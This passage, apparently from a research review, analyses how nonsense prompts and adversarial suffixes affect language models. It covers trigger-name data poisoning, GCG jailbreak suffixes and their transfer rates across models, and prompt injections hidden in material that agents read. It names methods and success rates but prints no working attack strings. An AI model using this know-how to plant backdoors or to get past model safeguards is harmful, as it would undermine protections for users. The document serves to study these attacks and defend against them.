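Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen a planted pattern. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added up to 100,000 lists that the same teacher wrote without the German instruction, in reply to prompts with other names or no name. With all 100,000 added, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

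Extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists for as long as on the largest mixture still produced no German. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. The effect also does not require a teacher with the student's weights, since it appeared when students learned obsolete bird names from a 19th-century book, again with the name Michael in each prompt. With 600 such examples, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names raised this to 71.9% for a Qwen model and 77.3% for a Gemma model.

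Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine a task, such as continuing a list, with the name. Either could account for the unusual behaviour, and training tends to credit the task because it is the larger feature. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this idea, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

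L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists assigning weight to the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added.

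As n_c grows, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This may explain why the number of poisoned examples needed was nearly constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments, since a pre-training corpus always contains plenty of text without the trigger. The link is speculative because Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, not pre-training, and their model does not explain why a Gemma student learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned examples with no clean ones.

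The similarity of the clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Web text has many near-copies that could provide a close contrast, such as pages from one template with and without a banner. If pre-training works the same way, the effect of a string depends on which near-copies a corpus keeps. A model trained on one corpus might then learn to react to a string while a model trained on another did not, even if the string were equally common in both.

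## Experiments on whether nonsense prompts carry usable information

The third claim of the shared-feature hypothesis is that adversarial strings work by activating patterns a model has learned. Counting strings in a corpus can't test this, because it only shows which patterns the model could have learned. Researchers have studied the claim with nonsense prompts, which people cannot read but which make a model respond much as a readable prompt would. Most of these prompts have harmless purposes, so safety training matters little, and experimenters can take them apart to find out what the effect depends on.

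### Hidden meaning, style and non-robust features

A string that looks like noise may contain the keywords of an ordinary request, out of order and mixed with fragments of code and foreign words. A careful reader could perhaps guess the request, and the model may recover it in a similar way.

A string may also push the model towards one style of answer, such as a numbered list, whatever the question is. People can see this style only in the answers.

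Under the shared-feature hypothesis, a nonsense prompt works because it contains a non-robust feature. Its effect should then remain when the recognisable words are removed or point to a different answer, and the pattern behind the effect should be measurable in the training text. The same string can contain both keywords and a non-robust feature, so finding keywords does not rule out a non-robust feature.

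### Strings that stand in for readable prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that produce the same outputs as a given readable prompt. They measured the distance between a readable prompt p* and a string p by

KL(p*, p) = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

where d is a text that the model writes in reply to p*. The distance is zero if both prompts make every reply equally likely. The first term does not depend on p, so the search only has to maximise the sum of log P(d | p) over a sample of replies. Melamed and colleagues drew 100 replies from Vicuna-7B for each of 100 prompts and searched with GCG.

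For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same replies and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. When the original prompt asked for two ways to aerate soil, GPT-4's readable guess had a distance of 19.4 and the garbled string 3.7. With natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original prompt is about 40 times less probable under the garbled string than under the original, but about 270 million times less probable under GPT-4's guess. The string still contains "aerate soil" and a word for "two ways" split between languages, so it looks like a case of hidden meaning.

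The starting point of the search made a large difference. Searches that began from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original prompt than the guess itself for 92% of the prompts. Searches that began from arbitrary tokens ended closer than GPT-4's guess for only 54%. Much of the content in the better strings may therefore be left over from GPT-4's readable guess.

Melamed and colleagues then gave the strings from the better searches to 14 models, and GPT-4 rated how faithfully each answer addressed the original prompt. The table shows how many strings out of 100 received each rating for six of the models.

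| Model | Faithful answer | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Gemini Pro gave slightly more faithful answers than Vicuna, the model used in the search. The strings also worked better on Gemini than on GPT-3.5, even though Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses, so distillation does not explain the pattern well. Hidden meaning in the strings is a better explanation, because a stronger model should be better at working out a garbled request. The study does not report ratings for the original readable prompts, so it does not show how much faithfulness each model lost when given the strings instead.

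A second transfer test used the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. Here the searches began from arbitrary tokens. The strings they found transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. Differences in training data cannot explain this asymmetry, since there were none.

Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, keeping only those that occur in an English corpus. The resulting strings were as close to the original prompts as those found using all 32,000, so under-trained tokens are unlikely to cause the effect.

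### Which tokens do the work

Melamed and colleagues tested whether nonsense prompts work only through a few keywords by replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown text. The replacement generally changed the model's output more for nonsense prompts than for readable ones, so the odd tokens seem to contribute too.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. They found 208. They then removed tokens from each string one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. At least one token could be removed from 73.2% of the strings, and those strings lost 2.6 tokens on average. The removed tokens made up roughly a fifth of all tokens in the set.

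If about a fifth of the tokens in a nonsense prompt are dispensable, removing one at random should break about four prompts in five. This is consistent with results on a different set of nonsense prompts. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) found that removing or replacing one random token broke more than 70% of them.

Rakotonirina and colleagues next tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training corpus. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such replacements was 303 but the median was only 15, which suggests that there are two kinds of token. Keywords can be replaced by only a few tokens, mostly ones with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Fillers can be replaced by almost any token, but removing them changes the continuation.

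Some replacements changed the output in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. When only one word of the continuation changed, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. The tendency is weak, but it suggests that the parts of a string contribute separately to its effect.

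The four researchers also looked at the continuation and marked the tokens they thought mattered. The marked tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others. People can therefore partly explain a nonsense prompt after seeing its effect, although predicting that effect in advance would be harder.

The order of the keywords matters. Shuffling all the tokens reduced the average overlap with the original continuation to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shuffling all but the last token reduced it to 0.06. Some of this drop probably comes from splitting words that consist of several tokens. Melamed and colleagues found that sensitivity to order depends on the model. Their garbled strings were less sensitive than nearly all the readable prompts on Pythia, but more sensitive than most of them on Mistral.

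Rakotonirina and colleagues then pruned the original Wikipedia passages in the same way. On average, they could delete 61% of a passage's tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving something close to a list of words. Readable prompts also contained keywords and fillers. Models evidently ignore much of the structure of ordinary text, and a search for a short string can exploit this. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports a similar effect in prompts for practical tasks. Its evolutionary search for parts to prune produced "gibberish" that matched or beat leading prompt-optimisation methods on several tasks.

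Hidden meaning does not fully explain how these strings work. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 24.1% of the tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues could not remove, compared with 46.6% of those they could. Cherepanova and Zou found that deleting all the punctuation broke 97% of their prompts. If nonsense prompts exploit non-robust features, these tokens are a likely place to find them. However, a token that only fills a position would also be impossible to remove, even if it predicted nothing in the training text.

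### Links to the training text

Cherepanova and Zou searched for 20-token strings that would make Llama 2 and Vicuna chat models produce chosen target sentences. The 800 targets came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a list of harmful statements. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target, and strings with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful.

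Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained fragments such as "wiki", although these never appeared in the targets. Strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". This is the closest these experiments come to the pattern the shared-feature hypothesis describes, because "wiki" on a web page is a good sign that encyclopaedic prose will follow, but deleting it would not change what the prose means.

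But a person who notices the association can easily understand it, so the fragment also works as a hint about the subject. The evidence consists of token frequencies. Cherepanova and Zou did not test whether removing these fragments weakened the prompts more than removing other tokens, and they did not measure how well "wiki" predicts such sentences in a corpus.

Two further results show that the strings depend on what the model has already learned. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the targets were random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou also used 60 factual sentences about Harry Potter as targets, both for Llama-2-7B and for a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The search succeeded 66% of the time on the original and 36% on the altered version. The strings seem to steer a model towards text to which it already assigns a fairly high probability.

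Rakotonirina and colleagues compared their strings with the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and found that most pairs of adjacent tokens inside the strings never occur in it. However, the pair formed by the last token of a string and the first token of the continuation was usually about as common as pairs in natural text. The last token was also the one they could least often remove or replace. Part of the effect therefore comes from a measurable pattern in the training data, but people also recognise this pattern, since it is the ordinary tendency of one word to follow another.

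This link may matter less for jailbreak suffixes. A chatbot's software places fixed markers between the user's text and the reply, so the last token of a suffix does not come directly before the first word of the reply.

Cherepanova and Zou also examined how Llama-2-7B represents the prompts by reducing its last-layer activations at the end of each prompt to two dimensions. Nonsense prompts, random tokens and readable prompts formed three separate clusters. The nonsense prompts were also slightly more regular than random tokens, though far less regular than readable text, by one measure of how well each token predicts the next.

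The separation is some evidence against the idea that the model converts a nonsense prompt into its readable equivalent. But all the readable prompts consisted of "Repeat this sentence" followed by the target, and this shared wording alone could explain why they formed a separate cluster. The map does show that the strings differ from random noise in some way that affects the model, but not which property is responsible.

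### Scrambled passages that other models can use

The nearest counterpart in text to the image relabelling experiment comes from Duan and colleagues, who tested both whether models can use unreadable text and whether they can learn from it. For a natural passage S, they searched for a string x that maximises

Σ log P_M(S | x, t), summed over models M and tasks t

where each task t is an instruction to reconstruct the passage, for example by translating the string into natural language. The search used Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. It began with the words of S in random order with exclamation marks inserted, then replaced tokens one at a time.

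Duan and colleagues replaced the original passages with the finished strings and asked readable questions about them. One set of 100 passages described invented people and companies, so that a model could not answer from memory. The other set contained 100 simple arithmetic problems. Each entry in the table is the share of correct answers.

| Model | Invented facts: natural | After search | Shuffled | Arithmetic: natural | After search | Shuffled |
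|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
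| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five models not used | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The search starts from shuffled passages, which are an important control because they contain all the original words. The higher scores after the search therefore cannot come from keywords alone. On models not used in the search, it recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to shuffling for invented facts, and somewhat less than half for arithmetic. Part of this gain probably came from putting the words in a more helpful order, since the search objective rewards any change that makes the original sentence easier to reconstruct.

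On arithmetic, the five outside models averaged 0.54 after the search, while the two models used in the search averaged 0.31. A string that exploited peculiarities of those two models should work best on them. The scores instead follow the models' general ability, as one would expect if the models were reconstructing a scrambled passage.

Models also have this ability before they are trained as assistants. Given eight readable worked examples, the pre-trained version of Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the unreadable arithmetic problems and 87% of the natural ones. Mistral-7B solved 38% and 71%.

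To find out which tokens the models used, Duan and colleagues removed each one and measured how much the final-layer activations changed. Removing words from the original passage tended to change the activations most. The model's representation of an unreadable passage also became more like that of the original when the relevant question followed it. They take this as a sign that the question helps the model put the keywords in order, though some of the increase in similarity may come from both inputs ending in the same question.

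Another control kept only the most influential tokens of the natural passage, in their original order. Given 70% of the tokens, the four models solved 12% to 25% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41% to 75% when given the searched strings. Duan and colleagues regard this as evidence that their strings preserve more of what models need. The comparison is uneven, however, because in the example they print, the shortened version is missing a number needed for the answer, while the searched string has all of them.

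The strings performed much worse when the search started without the original words and was barred from using them. This reported limitation of the method matters most for the shared-feature hypothesis, because it suggests that the transferable information depends heavily on words that people also recognise.

Models can write this kind of text themselves. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable. The compressed texts mixed languages, symbols, emojis and abbreviations. They were much less predictable to Llama-3-8B than the originals, with a perplexity of 177 compared with 9.6. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed texts than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy remained high.

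Other models could also use the compressed texts, but their success depended on which model had written them. On one reading-comprehension test, DeepSeek's model scored 94.4% with the full documents, 90.2% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4, 78.5% with its own compressed versions and 69.6% with Kimi's. These differences seem to reflect how clearly each model wrote rather than a code private to each model, since a model should do best with its own code. However, GPT-5.4 also tended to compress less than the others.

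*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that language models learned, during training, artificial languages with heavily altered sentence structure as long as the semantic content remained complete. Broken grammar alone is therefore not a major obstacle to a language model, so a model's response to ungrammatical text is weak evidence for non-robust features.

### Training on unreadable instructions

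Duan and colleagues also ran a training experiment like the image relabelling one, using LIMA, a dataset of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers. They replaced each instruction with an unreadable string, left the answer unchanged and fine-tuned three pre-trained models on these pairs. They compared these models with others trained on the readable instructions, which GPT-4 had shortened because the search could not handle long ones.

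GPT-4o compared the two versions' answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie.

Equal performance alone is weak evidence that nonsense prompts carry usable information, because a model can learn a good deal about answering questions from the answers. Duan and colleagues therefore trained two sets of control models, one with random tokens as instructions and one with no instructions. The table gives average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

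| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unreadable | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |

For Llama-3-70B, the unreadable instructions gave about 90% of the benefit that natural instructions gave over no instructions. The two smaller models had less to recover, because leaving out the instructions lowered their scores by only 0.041 and 0.023. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored highest after training with no instructions, at 0.579, compared with 0.552 for unreadable instructions and 0.545 for natural ones. The evidence that unreadable instructions teach something therefore comes mainly from the largest model and from questions with free-form answers.

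Duan and colleagues also tested whether models learn anything specific to the unreadable form. They trained four models on arithmetic problems and tested them on unreadable ones. Average accuracy was 31.8% after training on unreadable problems, 20.6% after training on natural ones, 14.5% without this training and 11.9% after training on random tokens. They conclude that unreadable text contains patterns of its own that generalise. The models may also have just become better at ignoring this type of noise, which would affect the scores in the same way.

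All of this evidence is weaker than the image evidence, because the readable content always agreed with the correct answer. In the fixed-replacement image experiment, the visible object pointed to the wrong label, so a network could learn something useful only from the perturbation. Duan and colleagues' unreadable instructions still contained words from the original instructions, and these words pointed to the right answer. A model could learn everything it needed from them and ignore the rest.

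A closer equivalent would keep the visible words of one instruction and add tokens that make a model respond as if given a different one. Researchers would then train a new model on these strings, paired with answers to the second instruction, and test it on readable versions of both. Any improvement on the second instruction could not come from the visible words. Without this conflict between the visible words and the answers, the recovered keywords show that models tolerate noise, but they don't show whether the noise is itself predictive.

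### Suffixes that carry a style

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested whether adversarial suffixes can be features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. They made two datasets of 1,000 harmless questions each, one with only poems as answers and the other with only numbered lists. For each dataset, they learned a suffix that made a model answer in that format, then checked whether the suffix also weakened refusals.

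The experiments used suffixes made from ordinary tokens and from free embedding vectors, which need not correspond to any text. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmless questions that people judged to have the intended format, and the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Suffix | Llama-2-7B: format | Llama-2-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: format | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered |
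|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 87.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Numbered points, tokens | 86.8 | 67.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Poem, vectors | 94.2 | 3.8 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| Numbered points, vectors | 98.4 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

On Llama-2-7B, both token suffixes produced their formats almost equally often, but only the one for numbered points weakened refusals. The effect on refusals must therefore depend at least partly on the format itself. Both suffixes weakened refusals on Mistral-7B, which had weaker safeguards.

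Zhao and colleagues also measured the correlation between the model's final activations for a harmful request and those for the same request with a suffix made of vectors. On Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.95 with the poem suffix and 0.47 with the suffix for numbered points. The poem suffix evidently changed the model's response to a harmful request very little, but the correlations do not explain why the other suffix changed it so much.

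Fine-tuning showed the same difference without any suffix. GPT-4o answered 4.9% of harmful requests after training on the harmless poems, 72.7% after training on the harmless numbered points, and 0.5% after training on harmless answers with no special format. A plausible reason is that numbered points often appear in helpful instructions and seldom in refusals, so a model that starts a list is likely to go on to answer. The format would then be a spurious feature, correlated with compliance but irrelevant to whether the model should comply.

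That would support a weaker version of the shared-feature hypothesis, in which a suffix exploits a learned association that people can also recognize. The suffixes may also be little more than garbled requests for a format. Zhao and colleagues did not compare them with a plain instruction to answer in numbered points, which would have helped test this possibility.

They also tested the reverse, learning suffixes from harmful examples and checking whether these produced a recognisable style on harmless questions. One suffix led to answers resembling programs in BASIC, an old programming language, and another to repetitive answers, each in somewhat more than half of cases. A third produced storytelling in only 23.8% of answers to harmless questions, but weakened refusals for 93.5% of harmful requests. Storytelling seems unlikely to explain that suffix's success, unless it appears much more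 often with harmful requests.

Zhao and colleagues could not identify a style in other suffixes. They note that such a suffix may contain no feature, or one that people fail to recognise. Their study covers only features that people can identify, and they leave open whether other suffixes work through non-robust features.

### Readable prompts unrelated to the task

A prompt can also change a model's performance without describing the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable system prompts about personas, rituals and formats, and rejected any that contained task-related words. "Spurious" here means irrelevant to the task, unlike in "spurious feature", where it means correlated with the answer in training data.

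On seven benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with irrelevant prompts, 68.0% with prompts optimised for each benchmark by another method, and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. For three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts scored slightly below the best alternative. Some of the larger model's gain may come from how complete or well formatted its answers were. With the general-purpose prompts, it scored only 47% to 83% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that should be easy for a model of its size, possibly because some answers stopped too early or did not match the format the grader expected.

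Batorski and colleagues compared the model's representations of the prompts and the task descriptions. The irrelevant prompts were about as similar to the descriptions as random text was, so they were probably not disguised instructions for solving the problems. But the measure could miss subtler hints. Prompts that made models choose the first option had themes of coming first, and prompts that led to wrong answers had themes of misdirection.

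They report that the prompts transfer poorly between models and benchmarks, and conclude that the effects are specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. The evidence is less clear for transfer between models. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers with prompts found for OLMo-3-7B and for two other models, each tested on the benchmark for which the search selected it.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-0.8B, OLMo's prompt | Qwen3.5-0.8B, its own prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo's prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, its own prompt |
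|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 53.2 | 36.5 | 38.7 |
| MATH500 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| MedQA | 38.0 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 40.4 |

Apart from Qwen on GSM8K, prompts borrowed from another model scored about one to five points lower than the models' own. But the models' own prompts were barely better than ordinary ones, if at all, so there was little benefit that could transfer. The large losses came from using a prompt on a different benchmark. OLMo's prompt for medical questions cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 89.7% to 14.2%, perhaps because the prompt called for a choice among options and the arithmetic problems have none.

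Batorski and colleagues also replaced the readable prompts with gibberish, keeping just enough English to specify the answer format. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with readable but irrelevant prompts, compared with 41.1% for the best ordinary prompt. The remaining English may account for much of the improvement, since the gibberish and the readable prompts both specified an answer format. Gibberish was less effective at steering the model to a particular answer. The best gibberish prompt made it choose the first option 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for a readable prompt.

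## How often adversarial strings transfer, and between which language models

Many nonsense prompts work on several models, but researchers have mostly studied ones that elicit harmless output. Transfer is much less consistent for suffixes meant to overcome a refusal. Published success rates range from almost 90% to less than 2% on models that weren't used to find the suffix. The rates vary partly because researchers paired different models and partly because they counted successes differently.

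### The 2023 results

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and reported that they succeeded on 87.9% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 53.6% to GPT-4, 66% to Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% to Claude 2. A request counted as a success if any of several suffixes got an answer. Single suffixes did worse, as the table shows. It gives the percentage of 388 requests that each model answered, and its last row is slightly lower for the GPT models than the figures in the paper's text.

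| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

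The search optimised the suffixes to make a model begin by agreeing, but a plain English instruction to do so had far less effect, so the suffixes were not just garbled versions of that instruction. Adding Guanaco to the source models in the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but did not help on GPT-4. The choice of source models therefore mattered a great deal, though three suffixes are too few to show a pattern.

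The GPT-3.5 rate may be unusually high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Zou and colleagues also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model. The highest and lowest rates are therefore unreliable measures of how much two independently trained models have in common.

### Models trained on preferences

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the search with the same source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured only how much each suffix increased harmful answers, and judged harm with a classifier instead of looking for stock refusal phrases.

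Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training for safety (training on comparisons between better and worse answers). On average, suffixes did not increase harmful responses from Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B or one version of Starling-7B, all of which had received this training. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

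Suffixes also failed to transfer between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, two sizes of one model that presumably learned from much the same text. This is only weak evidence against the shared-feature hypothesis, because a suffix must work on its source model before it can be used to test whether another model shares the weakness, and these hardly did. Those optimised on Llama-2-13B increased harmful answers from that model by only 4 percentage points on average. When the search used both sizes together, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers from either.

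The results show that preference training makes working suffixes hard to find and blocks most suffixes found on weaker models. Low transfer therefore does not rule out shared features. Meade and colleagues found that models trained to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack than preference-trained models, even when they refused most plain harmful requests. Learning to refuse seems largely separate from learning to withstand noise.

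### Rates on newer models

Agents are language models that use tools such as email on a user's behalf. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, researchers hid instructions in material an agent would read and surrounded each instruction with 30 tokens that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B. They then tried the same text on seven other models. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

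| Model | Tokens optimised for one task | Tokens optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

The rates cover only attacks that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which avoids the problem with the Llama results. The tokens may still explain only part of the transfer within the Qwen family, because the readable instruction alone succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in one of the four simulated settings and about 20% in another, though almost never in the other two.

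The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other commercial models do. The evidence is thin because it comes from 20 combinations of tasks and appears only for the tokens optimised for many tasks.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) ran GCG on 20 open models, with 100 harmful requests for each, and tested the suffixes on five target models. The next table shows the percentage that succeeded before any defence was added.

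| Target model | Suffixes found on the target itself | Suffixes found on 18 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 3 | 3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1 | 2 |

Only the Mistral row tells us much about transfer, because on the other four targets, suffixes made for other models did about as badly as suffixes made for the target itself. These low success rates seem to be partly due to this set of suffixes, since a second GCG run in the same study succeeded on at least 32% of requests to Vicuna and Qwen. When the attacks are this weak, low transfer is not evidence that the models lack common features.

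Measured transfer rates also depend on what counts as success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attack strategies, rather than noise-like strings, that an evolutionary search had developed against different generations of Google's Gemma models. The strategies produced harmful answers 12.3–33.7% of the time on the generation they were developed against and 1.4–7.9% of the time on the others. The other generations failed to refuse far more often, 44–52% of the time for two of them and 14–18% for Gemma 4, the most resistant, but most of these answers contained nothing harmful. An earlier version of the paper counted non-refusals as successful transfer, which made the reported rates several times higher.

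Transferred attacks can still succeed against newer commercial models. *JailBound* (2026) optimised prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and reports average success rates of 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The agent study used a different method and task, so the difference between its rates and these cannot be attributed to the models. The most aggressively optimised prompts transferred less well than a second set on all nine commercial models tested. *JailBound* suggests that these prompts had overfitted to Qwen, and Zou and colleagues saw the same tendency late in their searches.

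### Why transfer is often one-sided

Attacks often transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to plant malicious instructions in material that agents read. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but worked 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. An attack did not always work again even on the model it had already broken. The repeat rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or more, so a transfer rate of around 50% is closer to full transfer than it looks.

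The same asymmetry appears with noise-like suffixes. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2, which had the stronger safeguards, transferred better to a Qwen model than suffixes optimised on the Qwen model did to Llama. Nonsense prompts also transferred better from large Pythia models to small ones than from small to large.

The amount of text that two models share is the same whichever model the attack comes from, so it cannot by itself explain this difference. A simpler explanation is that an attack must be strong enough to overcome its target's defenses, and a search on a weakly defended model can stop at a weaker attack than a search on a well-defended one. An attack's strength may depend partly on how far the string moves a model's activations away from the refusal direction, the internal direction that drives refusals.

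A fair test of the fourth claim in the hypothesis, that transfer follows overlap in training data, would therefore need to compare attacks of similar strength on targets with similar defences. Otherwise a weakly defended model will seem to share more features with other models than it does, and a well-defended one fewer.

### Similar representations

Angell and colleagues accounted for the strength of each jailbreak when they tested whether representation similarity predicts transfer. Each of their 20 models answered 10,329 adversarial inputs ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength is its average score on the source model. The jailbreak succeeds on the target model if its highest score there is at least 0.5.

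To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the k other prompts with the nearest activations. If G is the set of links from each prompt to its nearest neighbours in one model, and G′ is the same set for the other model, the similarity is

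m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

In a hypothetical example with four prompts, A to D, and k = 1, one model has the links A→B, B→A, C→D and D→C, and the other has A→B, B→A, C→B and D→C. The models share three of the five distinct links, so m = 3/5 = 0.6. If a share s of each model's links also appears in the other model, m = s/(2 − s), which is lower than s unless s is 0 or 1.

Angell and colleagues set k to 100. By the same formula, a similarity of 0.28 means that two models share about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, compared with about one by chance. The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so it ignores the scale and orientation of the activations. Refusals also have little influence on it because the prompts are harmless.

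Angell and colleagues then checked whether a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their transfer score is the probability that a jailbreak that succeeds on the target model is stronger on the source model than one that fails on the target, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They averaged the scores for the two directions between each pair of models. The most similar pairs never scored badly, while dissimilar pairs varied. The relation between similarity and transfer scores was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

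This score measures whether the same jailbreaks work best on both models, not how many work. A target that resists nearly every attack can still have a high score if the few that succeed were also the strongest on the source model. Averaging the two directions also removes the asymmetry between strong and weak models. The result is good evidence that similar models have similar weak points, but it doesn't predict success rates like those in the tables above.

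Wertheizer and colleagues looked at success rates directly, using GCG suffixes, and found a more complicated relation. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts from a table for each model of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. After centring the tables, it compares them:

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

where K₁ and K₂ are the two tables and ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The value is 1 if the tables are proportional.

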